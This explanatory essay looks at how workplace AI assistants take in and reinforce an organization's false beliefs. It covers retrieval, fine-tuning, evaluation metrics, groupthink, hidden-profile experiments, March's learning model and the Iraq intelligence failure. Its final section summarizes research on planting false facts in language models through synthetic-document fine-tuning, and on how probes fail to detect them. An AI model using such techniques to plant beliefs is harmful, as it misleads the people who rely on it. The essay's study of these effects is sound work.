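# AI assistants that absorb and entrench an organization's mistaken beliefs

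## What the problem is and how a workplace assistant gets its information

Many organizations now give their staff an AI assistant, a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) that answers questions and drafts documents, often using the organization's own files. Those files contain mistakes, and the assistant can repeat them to staff, who may take its answers as independent confirmation of what they already believe. An institutional misconception is a false claim about the world that an organization's members or documents treat as settled.

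The harm happens in three steps. First, the assistant takes in the mistake. Then it repeats the mistake in its answers, usually in fluent prose and often with a link to a source. Finally, an employee treats the answer as independent evidence and holds the belief more firmly. The last step matters as much as the other two, because an employee who knows that an answer only summarizes the company wiki can give it the same weight as the wiki.

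In an invented example, a software firm believes its customers leave because of price. The belief comes from one small survey, but five later documents repeat it: a quarterly review, a sales guide, a pricing proposal, a board presentation and a page for new hires. Most of the customers actually left because they could not set up the product. A new product manager, who half suspects this, asks the assistant why customers leave. The assistant answers that price is the main reason and links to three of the documents. The manager decides not to look into setup and proposes a discount.

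*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar loop on a much larger scale, in which people and language models reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population converges on false ones, which are then hard to change with opposing evidence. A firm is smaller and more closed, with fewer sources and often one assistant for everybody, so this might happen faster there, though that is a guess. Researchers have run experiments on the separate steps, but no known field study has measured the whole sequence inside a real organization.

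Some of the evidence on the third step comes from people who screen proposals for new products and ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which evaluators received pass-or-fail recommendations from an AI, some with a written rationale. The rationale made evaluators more likely to comply, especially when the recommendation was to reject, but it did not make them better at telling the AI's right judgments from its wrong ones. Evaluators who received a rationale also spent less effort on the submissions themselves. The experiment did not examine whether the AI had picked up a mistake from their employer.

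### What an organization's documents can settle

Only claims that an organization can't make true by writing them down can be institutional misconceptions. If the software firm writes a refund policy that grants thirty days, customers have thirty days, and an assistant that copies the policy is right. An outdated copy can still mislead, but someone can fix that by finding the current one. The firm can't, however, make price the reason customers leave by writing that it is, no matter how senior the author is or how many documents agree.

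One sentence can make both sorts of claim. "Support answers every ticket within four hours" may be a promise, which the document settles, or a description of what happens, which only the ticket log can settle. The same goes for questions people ask an assistant. Microsoft's overview of a service for customizing its Copilot assistant gives the example of a plant supervisor who asks for the approved lockout/tagout procedure, the steps for cutting a machine's power before anyone works on it. The plant's documents settle which procedure the plant has approved but not whether it keeps people safe, which the supervisor could ask next in the same chat.

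### How firms deploy assistants

Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* that firms usually buy a business version of a product like ChatGPT, modify it little or not at all, and open it to every employee. Employees use it for research, editing and brainstorming, and hand over thinking they used to do alone or with colleagues. They therefore ask many more questions that no internal document can settle than they would if they only used it to look up things like the leave policy.

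The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no measurements. It proposes that firms deliberately choose an assistant's outlook, and describes three options. A supportive assistant reflects the firm's values, goals and strategy. The firm creates one by training the model further on company data or guidelines. An adversarial assistant challenges how people interpret those values and looks for weaknesses in their plans. A diverse assistant presents the views of several stakeholders, such as customers, employees and investors, and leaves the choice to the user.

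The supportive kind bears most directly on institutional misconceptions. Broestl and colleagues warn that if the leadership's goals are flawed (their example is prioritizing speed over user safety), the assistant may reinforce the flaw, make the dominant view look more reasonable than it is, and discourage employees who see things differently. They are mostly concerned with values. An assistant would plausibly reinforce a false belief about why customers leave in the same way, but that extends their argument.

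An assistant isn't necessarily safe just because the firm leaves the model as the vendor built it. The firm can still give it the five documents on price.

### Four routes into the assistant

A language model writes by predicting likely continuations of a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, compare the model to an experienced consultant who answers from memory and judgement and is sometimes confidently wrong. The model's prior knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone. That knowledge comes largely from public text, so a newly bought model has little or no information about the firm's private affairs. Internal material must reach it through further training or the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers.

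Standing instructions are the simplest way to give an assistant information. The operator writes a text, often called a system prompt, and the software places it ahead of every conversation. The text can contain claims about the world ("our customers are sensitive to price, so stress value for money") and tell the model where to look for answers. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions from a month-long pilot at Bloomberg, in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an assistant. They required the model to answer only from the documents supplied, and to reply that it lacked sufficient information if those were not enough. Such an instruction makes the model less likely to invent answers. At the software firm, it would also keep the model from using what it had learned from public text about why people abandon software. Someone other than the employer may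 write the instructions. Anthropic, for example, maintains those for "Ask Your Org", a ready-made project that uses its model Claude to search a company's tools.

Retrieval means searching a document store and placing the passages found in the prompt. Badagi and colleagues call it the most widely adopted way of giving a model a firm's private knowledge. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot adds relevant content from files and other work data to the user's request and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. It then runs further checks on the response before showing it to the user. OpenAI's version draws on applications such as Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub. *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* promises citations with every response so that users can "trust the results".

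Both companies limit the search to what the individual user may already open. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* states this explicitly. The limit protects confidential files, but it can also bias an answer. Suppose the software firm keeps complaints about setup in a support system that the product manager cannot open. The assistant cannot search those complaints for the manager, so it is left with the material on price, which everybody can read.

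Some assistants also keep a memory of past conversations. A notice from Microsoft (2025), updated in September 2026, describes a Copilot memory that uses chat history to personalize responses, with general release starting that month. Such memory usually works by storing text and adding some of it to later prompts. A manager who has spent weeks discussing discounts may therefore get answers that start from price, even when the question doesn't mention price.

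Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen texts, is the only one of the four routes that changes the model's weights. Microsoft describes two main techniques for its Copilot Tuning service, which it labels an early access preview. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, receives scores, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. In Microsoft's example, if users positively rate a response to a question about vacation policy, training reinforces that response and the model reuses it in similar cases. That seems fine for vacation policy, but when the question is why customers leave, a good rating may only show that the answer matched what the user already thought.

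To prepare the data, Microsoft's process converts the organization's content into plain text with one statement per line, so a line reading "customers leave because of price" could end up some distance from the line that gives the size of the survey. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance on responsible use that fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge and that inaccuracies in the training data can cause errors.

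| Route | What reaches the model | Changes the weights? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A text placed before every conversation | No | Until someone edits the text |
| Retrieved documents | Passages found for the current question | No | One answer, unless the conversation carries them forward |
| Stored memory | Material from earlier conversations | No | Across conversations, until someone deletes it |
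| Fine-tuning | Training examples, before anyone asks a question | Yes | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |

How hard a mistake is to correct depends on the last column. If the software firm deletes the sales guide, a retrieval system stops finding it once the search index updates. A fine-tuned model is slower to correct. Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning Expert Answers agent template (early access preview)* warns that information from deleted files may keep appearing in responses until the customer retrains the agent. This can happen even though the training mainly teaches the agent to search better. The same page recommends using one set of files for both search and training in most cases, so a mistake in those files can reach an answer through both the prompt and the weights.

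### Why ordinary accuracy checks miss the problem

Firms do test their assistants. Most of the common tests, however, compare the answer with the documents. A widely used measure, faithfulness, has this formula in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*:

Faithfulness = (claims in the answer that the given context supports) ÷ (all claims in the answer)

Suppose the software firm's assistant gives an answer with four claims, including that price is the main reason customers leave, and the retrieved documents support all four. The answer scores 4/4, or 1. If the assistant instead said, correctly, that most customers left because setup failed, the answer would be more accurate but would score only 3/4, or 0.75, because no retrieved document supports that claim.

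A variant of the measure counts only contradictions. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems that retrieved documents, and 0.978 for a model that received none. The model without documents had no context to contradict, and the paper treats its higher score as an artifact of the measurement.

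*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that a response can be grounded, meaning that its claims trace back to a source, and still be incorrect because the source is wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, tests grounding and factual accuracy separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro at staying within a supplied document (74.2% to 69.0%) but lower on factual questions answered from memory (63.2% to 76.4%).

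In the document test, a response counts as accurate if it properly addresses the request and each of its claims is either grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding. In one example, the request is for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the context is the company's own financial report. A vague reply fails because it doesn't answer the question. A reply that gives the report's reasons passes, whether or not management was right about why revenue fell.

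Kabra and colleagues' system does very well by this standard. The model copies passages from the retrieved documents, a program checks that their five-word sequences occur in the source, and only text that passes goes into the answer. On about 500 questions from the Bloomberg pilot, 93% of the answers from the larger of two models cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient, compared with 73% under ordinary prompting. The model never linked to a page outside the retrieved set. For questions about internal policy, which made up part of the pilot, this is close to what a firm should want. Kabra and colleagues' claim that the check actively prevents the spread of misinformation holds when the model has invented the evidence. But if the mistake is in the wiki, the system will quote it exactly and highlight the sentence.

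The test questions often come from the same files too. In Microsoft's Expert Answers template, the customer uploads sample files, the system generates questions and answers from them, and a built-in accuracy metric compares each response with a "golden" answer derived from the customer's data. If the sales guide is among the samples, the mistake about price can end up in the answer key. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* warns that metrics based on narrow or biased test data can "look confident but be wrong". It also reports that most evaluation workflows rely primarily on generated data, and it recommends generating questions from a firm's knowledge sources to test whether answers stay grounded in them. This is a sensible way to test grounding, but it cannot reveal errors in the sources.

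Microsoft also advises having a person validate a tuned model's output. At the software firm, that person has probably read the board presentation and the sales guide, and would approve the answer about price. Catching the error would take evidence outside those documents, such as the support tickets or a few calls to customers who left.

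## How organizations form mistaken beliefs and keep them

Long before the software firm had an assistant, people there believed that price drove customers away. Psychologists and organization theorists have studied for decades how groups settle on such beliefs. The evidence for their best-known explanation, groupthink, is weak. Two lesser-known lines of research explain more: experiments on facts that only one member of a group knows, and a simulation of what happens when people conform too quickly.

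### Groupthink

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain why capable advisers sometimes make terrible decisions together. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from cases in American foreign policy. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists the four failures he began with: Admiral Kimmel's neglect of the defense of Pearl Harbor despite warnings, Truman's decision to send troops into North Korea, Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared these with two decisions that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered the best example of groupthink.

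*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lists the conditions for groupthink. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, though cohesion alone isn't enough. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a preferred answer, if it has no methodical way of making decisions, or if its members share a background and ideology. Stress also contributes, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of improving on the leader's plan. A temporary loss of confidence, such as after a recent failure, has the same effect.

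Janis then described eight symptoms:

- Members feel invulnerable.
- They take the group's morality for granted.
- They explain away warnings.
- They see their opponents as stereotypes.
- They put pressure on anyone who dissents.
- They keep their own doubts to themselves.
- They believe that everyone agrees.
- Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

These symptoms supposedly produce seven defects in the decision process, such as considering too few alternatives or making no plan for failure, and the defects make a bad outcome likely. Janis counted a case as groupthink only if practically all the symptoms were present, along with the conditions and the defects.

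The theory was also meant for tense, high-stakes decisions, as Aldag (2022) points out in *Groupthink*. Even if the theory were entirely correct, it would mostly not apply to a firm's view of why customers leave, repeated over a year of routine meetings.

### How the theory did in tests

Groupthink has been tested little for such a famous idea. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, or about one a year. Esser's review covers eleven laboratory studies, nearly all of which used different tasks and measured the same things in different ways.

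In one of the earliest experiments, by Matie Flowers in 1977, students played school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution. Groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

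Later studies mostly supported Flowers on both points. Cohesion, which Janis thought essential, had little effect or the opposite of the one he predicted. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Esser also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of nine laboratory studies, which found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may harm decisions in large groups held together by personal liking. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues analyzed accounts of ten political decisions. They found that the pursuit of agreement was strongly linked to insulation, a lack of impartial leadership and other faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to cohesion.

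The leadership result is the most consistent one in this literature, but Aldag and Fuller think it is partly true by definition. If a leader promotes one option and prevents open discussion of the rest, the group will of course examine fewer options. That is a fair objection to measuring the effect by the number of proposals, but it applies less to the finding that members mentioned fewer facts, since a leader can push a solution without stopping people from saying what they know.

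There is also little evidence that groupthink makes decisions worse. Turner and Pratkanis found that few experiments had produced the poor decisions it is supposed to cause.

Aldag and Fuller's larger complaint is that the theory is too deterministic. In it, certain conditions cause a craving for agreement, which causes a set of symptoms, which cause defects, which cause failure. They knew of no study that had tested the whole chain, and none whose results all fitted it. The chain also leaves out other reasons people go along with a group, such as protecting a career or an alliance, or thinking the majority is right. Researchers who start from a known disaster also tend to find a bad process behind it, because knowing that something failed makes the process look worse. Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, urged their colleagues to drop the theory's "artificial determinism"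 altogether.

Esser disagreed and thought it was too early to judge the theory. The laboratory studies had given students hypothetical problems, and researchers had no settled way of creating or measuring cohesion, so the failures might have been due to flaws in the tests. That defense was reasonable in 1998 but has since become harder to make. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a role-playing experiment. Aldag reports that two results came out as predicted and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

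It seems best to keep the finding about leaders and treat the rest as a loose label. A manager who opens the meeting with "we all know it's price" will probably hear fewer facts about setup, even if nobody there feels invulnerable or likes the manager.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also go wrong when everyone is calm, honest and wants the right answer. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which the members of a group together had all the facts they needed, but no single member did.

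University students read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, which other students had rated as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many positive facts as B or C and no more negative facts than either.

In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that A looked bad to each member individually. Every member read all four negative facts about A but only two of the eight positive ones, and each had a different two. They made B look good by showing every member all of its positive facts but only one of its four negative ones.

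| Candidate | Full profile: positive / neutral / negative | What each member read: positive / neutral / negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. If the four people shared everything they knew, they would have the full profiles and choose A. In a third version, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that some members leaned towards B and others towards C, because they expected disagreement to draw out more information.

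The groups generally failed to choose A. They chose whichever candidate had the most support before they started talking. Memory tests before and after the discussion indicated that talking tended to preserve members' distorted impressions of the candidates.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People mostly bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person in a group of four who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

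The result has held up much better than groupthink. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, a very large difference of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

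Talking a lot about what everyone knows may do little harm in itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, as usual, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose. Some groups would still pick the wrong candidate after hearing every fact, because people tend to judge new facts by how well they fit the preference they came in with.

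The software firm also has a hidden profile. Everybody has read that customers leave because of price, but the evidence about setup is split among several employees. One support agent remembers a customer who gave up at the import screen, another remembers a broken login, and an account manager once heard something similar on a call. None of them has enough evidence to challenge the claim in a board presentation, and they may not realize that the others have any.

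Each of these experiments lasted a single meeting, though, and the researchers had arranged the evidence to mislead. The experiments can't show how a belief survives for years while people join and leave.

### How fast conformity lowers what everyone knows

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models that longer process with a computer simulation. The simulation includes no real firms or people, so it shows what follows from its assumptions but not how common the problem is.

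The model has 50 people and an "organizational code", which is the organization's official version of the truth. In a real organization, this would sit in the rules, procedures and norms. The world consists of 30 facts, each randomly assigned a true value of 1 or −1. On every fact, each person and the code hold a belief of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. People start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions.

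In each period, learning goes in both directions:

1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a person believes something else, the person adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁. A high *p*₁ means that people conform fast.
2. The code learns from people, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code on some fact, the code may change. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ, where *k* is the number of these people who disagree with it minus the number who don't. A high *p*₂ means that the code changes readily.

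Suppose the code lists price as the cause, and seven employees have more accurate beliefs overall than the code. Five of them blame setup and two blame price, so *k* is 5 − 2 = 3. If *p*₂ is 0.5, the mistake stays in the code with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. If *p*₂ is 0.1, the probability is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Nobody in the model checks a fact against the world. Knowledge improves only because the code copies better-informed people and everybody copies the code, including its mistakes. Eventually all 50 people and the code agree on everything, and their shared beliefs, true or false, stop changing.

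March ran each setting 80 times. Slower conformity led to more knowledge in the end, and the best results by far came when the code learned quickly from people who conformed slowly. When people conformed quickly, it was better for the code to learn slowly.

Conforming is sensible for each individual, because the code is usually more accurate than the average person. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, and when people conform quickly, those who are right adopt the code's mistakes before it can learn from them. Suppose an employee is right about setup and the code is wrong. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and the code doesn't change, the employee has a 10% chance of still holding the correct belief after one period and a 1 in 100,000 chance after five. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the chance after five periods is 59%.

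Having some people who conform slowly helps an organization learn. For any given average learning rate, a mixture of fast learners (*p*₁ of 0.9) and slow ones (0.1) ended up knowing more than a population in which everyone learned at the same rate. Along the way, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. People therefore have little reason to choose to learn slowly, and an organization may end up with too few who do.

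New staff can also correct an organization's mistaken beliefs. In another version of the model, people leave at random and are replaced by recruits with random beliefs. The recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but a few are right where the code is wrong. A moderate amount of turnover therefore improves the code when people conform fast. If they conform slowly, the organization already has enough disagreement, and turnover only reduces its knowledge.

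Turnover matters most when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to chance, because no disagreement was left to correct it. With 10% of people leaving each period, accuracy stayed at a moderate level. March warns that this benefit would shrink considerably if the organization hired people who already thought as it did.

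People in March's model can't check their beliefs against the world, whereas real employees can, for instance by phoning ten former customers. But in another way the model makes mistakes easier to correct than they are in a real firm, because the code learns only from people whose beliefs are more accurate. A real firm can't easily tell who those people are, and may listen to whoever is senior or wrote the last report.

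An AI assistant may play the role of the code, though this is an inference that March's simulation doesn't test. An assistant that answers everyone from the same files could raise *p*₁, because people would get the official view in seconds instead of picking it up over months. New hires might lose their doubts about price in the first week. The assistant would also learn from whatever the firm had written down, whereas the code learns from the best-informed employees. But if the assistant used its prior knowledge to point out possible errors in the files, it could function more like one of March's recruits.

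### Iraq's weapons

US intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war is probably the best-documented case of an institution's mistaken belief. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

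The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* that most of the main judgments in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction either overstated the underlying reporting or lacked support in it. In 2005, the Robb-Silberman report, by a presidential commission led by federal judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, found that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

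The belief was reasonable at first, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden programs from inspectors in the 1990s. But it became very hard to disprove. Both inquiries describe analysts who read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and discounted contrary evidence, sometimes on the grounds that Iraq was good at concealment.

The case for mobile biological weapons laboratories depended on one man. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence about them, and the Germans passed the reports to the Americans. According to the Robb-Silberman report, virtually all of the agencies' information on the laboratories came from Curveball, who had made it up. American analysts had no chance to question him before the war. They did have a large number of reports, and the commission criticized the daily briefings for senior officials because repetition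 made a few sources look like many. (This is double counting, a problem that a later section takes up.)

The agencies also built new assessments on earlier ones. The Senate committee called this "layering": analysts took an earlier judgment as a starting point and failed to carry its uncertainty forward. The arithmetic shows why this matters. If one judgment has a 70% chance of being true, and a second has a 70% chance of being true provided the first is, the chance that both are true is only 49%. An analyst who treats the first as settled will still report 70%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

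The Robb-Silberman report gives a good example from the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. Analysts saw a certain type of tanker truck in satellite images and took it as a sign of chemical weapons activity. They then saw more such activity and inferred that Iraq had resumed production. The trucks also had ordinary uses, and the apparent increase may have come from American satellites photographing the sites more often.

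The Senate committee blamed a "group think" dynamic, and Aldag includes the invasion in a long list of events that people have attributed to groupthink, from the Salem witch trials to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The word is harmless as a name for too much agreement, but Janis's theory fits this case poorly because the analysts weren't a close-knit group. They worked in many agencies, and thousands of them never met. March's code seems a better comparison, because the analysts shared a stock of written assessments. Each new paper started from the official view and then became part of it.

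### What gets written down

An assistant can learn about doubts within an organization only if someone records them, and there is some evidence that people often don't.

In Leana's groupthink experiment, groups with a directive leader tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private. Minutes of those meetings would have shown the decision but not the doubts. Esser also describes how Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases and concluded that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had gone along in public without being persuaded.

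The Robb-Silberman report describes one of the most important warnings in the Iraq case. At a lunch in the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence officer told a senior CIA official that Curveball might be a fabricator. CIA managers later gave the commission conflicting accounts of how widely the warning had been shared. Curveball's claims, meanwhile, reached every reader of the National Intelligence Estimate.

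Writing a doubt down doesn't always help either. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that another source on the mobile laboratories was a fabricator. But it failed to withdraw the source's original report, which was still used in the estimate. Caveats also disappeared between the classified estimate and the public paper on Iraq's weapons released the same month. The Senate committee criticized the public paper for leaving out phrases such as "we judge" that had marked claims as opinions.

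The State Department's intelligence bureau, however, did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the classified National Intelligence Estimate printed its dissent. These estimates customarily have a place for disagreement, which most company documents lack.

Ordinary firms may lose objections as readily as the intelligence agencies did. This is unknown but plausible, because people write documents mainly to record what they decided and what others should do next. At the software firm, the head of support might tell a pricing meeting that half the complaints are about setup. Someone says they should look into that, and the meeting moves on. The minutes read: "Churn driven by price. Agreed to pilot a 15% discount." When the firm later gives its documents to an assistant, they include the minutes but not the remark about setup.

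## What a model learns when it is fine-tuned on an organization's documents

If the software firm fine-tunes a model on its archive, the training text will include the minutes that give price as the reason customers leave. The model might only learn to repeat that claim when someone asks why customers leave. But it might also start to use the claim in other work, such as a sales forecast or a product plan, when nobody has mentioned departing customers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models do learn to apply claims in this broader way, at least when researchers write the training documents for that purpose.

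This is probably because training rewards the model for predicting each document well. With only one document about price, memorizing a sentence may be enough. But when a forecast, a sales script and a hiring plan all assume that price drives customers away, the model will predict all three better if it treats price as the general reason customers leave.

### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a model can take in a false claim. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Safety researchers sometimes want to give a model a false belief on purpose, and the team wanted to know whether it would last. They were not studying companies. "Belief" here means that a model acts consistently as if a claim were true, whether or not it experiences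 anything.

For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the documents. The documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a full set cost roughly $80 to generate. The researchers mixed 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. Without the web texts, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

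They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Invented events from before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections |
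| Invented events from after it ended | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The study compared fine-tuning with prompting and direct model editing. For prompting, it used the most convincing of 20 system prompts that another model had written. Direct model editing finds where a model stores the link between two ideas and rewrites it, so that "cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

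### Three tests of belief

The researchers first tested generality, meaning whether the model used a false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they asked the model for smart-oven software, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Fine-tuned models regularly used the false claims, though less often when a claim was blatantly false. Prompted models did so too, but directly edited models mostly didn't.

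Some of the effects appeared in answers on topics far from the original claim. One model had learned that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a master's program in finance should require psychology courses, the model recommended them and cited research by Dr. Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher in the training documents. Similarly, a manager at the software firm might ask which features to build next year and get a plan organized around a cheaper subscription.

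The second test measured how robust the beliefs were to challenge. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most beliefs from fine-tuning survived, except the blatantly false ones, but beliefs from prompts often did not. For example, Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment. After the warning, the prompted model gave the correct result, but the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

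Asking the model to think harder didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues gave a fine-tuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its answer, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that training may not have taught current models to question their own beliefs, so later models might do better.

The third test examined internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the model as it processes a statement. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using these patterns. Standard probes mostly classified the planted claims as true, whether they were introduced by prompting or fine-tuning. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to pick out the false ones. The probes caught most of them but missed every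 invented event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the claims the probes caught, because the probes may have picked up other traces of the synthetic documents.

A later finding may matter more to an employee than any of these. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned 25 versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one false fact each. When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, whereas the fine-tuned models presented the fact as their own knowledge. An employee who reads "according to the documents provided" knows where the answer came from, but after fine-tuning, the claim about price could look like general knowledge about software customers.

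The fine-tuned models also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Their scores on three standard capability benchmarks hardly changed, so a firm that checked only those benchmarks would not have noticed the decline.

### Why plausible falsehoods last

A blatant falsehood conflicts with much of what the model has already learned. A model that had learned a false law of gravity through fine-tuning used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when researchers asked the model to criticize a text containing it. Fine-tuning had added the new claim without removing the old knowledge, and the model's answer depended on how the researchers asked.

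Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts would last. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this probability explained around 60% of the variation in how well the facts lasted. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

Two other experiments also suggest that fine-tuning does not easily overwrite what a model has already learned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on answers that were wrong to different degrees. Afterwards, the model's open-ended answers were about as wrong as its training data, but its probabilities on multiple-choice questions still favored the true answer. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the training data were right and the model was confidently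 wrong. Those errors also tended to resist correction. A model's resistance to a blatant falsehood therefore seems to depend on how strongly it already favors another answer, whether or not that answer is true.

An organization's mistaken beliefs are rarely blatant, since people there would otherwise have noticed them. The claim that this firm's customers left over price is plausible, because price does drive customers away from many firms. The model also has no prior knowledge of why these customers left, so the claim most resembles an invented event from after the training data ended, the kind of claim that even the specialized probes missed. This comparison is an inference, because none of the 24 facts was about a private organization, but it suggests that a firm can't rely on the model's general knowledge to keep the model from adopting the firm's mistakes.

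Using a larger model may not help. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, the planted beliefs were at least as firmly entrenched in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

### What made the documents effective

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues examine which features of the documents mattered. They started with poor documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the description of the invented world, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description and stating the claim more directly both helped a lot, while making the documents look realistic helped much less.

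The apparent credibility of the sources made no clear difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and the models learned the false facts about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. If the finding about sources carries over to a firm, a page for new hires could affect the model about as much as a board presentation of the same length, and a report on setup problems wouldn't have more influence just because it was carefully researched.

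The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well as models trained on varied documents when asked directly about the claim, but those trained on varied documents were much more likely to use it in other tasks. This is the best evidence for the explanation of why training spreads a claim. It also fits how a misconception moves through a firm, from a quarterly review into a sales guide and then into a pricing proposal.

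The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Few firms have written that much about why customers leave. For the more plausible facts, though, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same.

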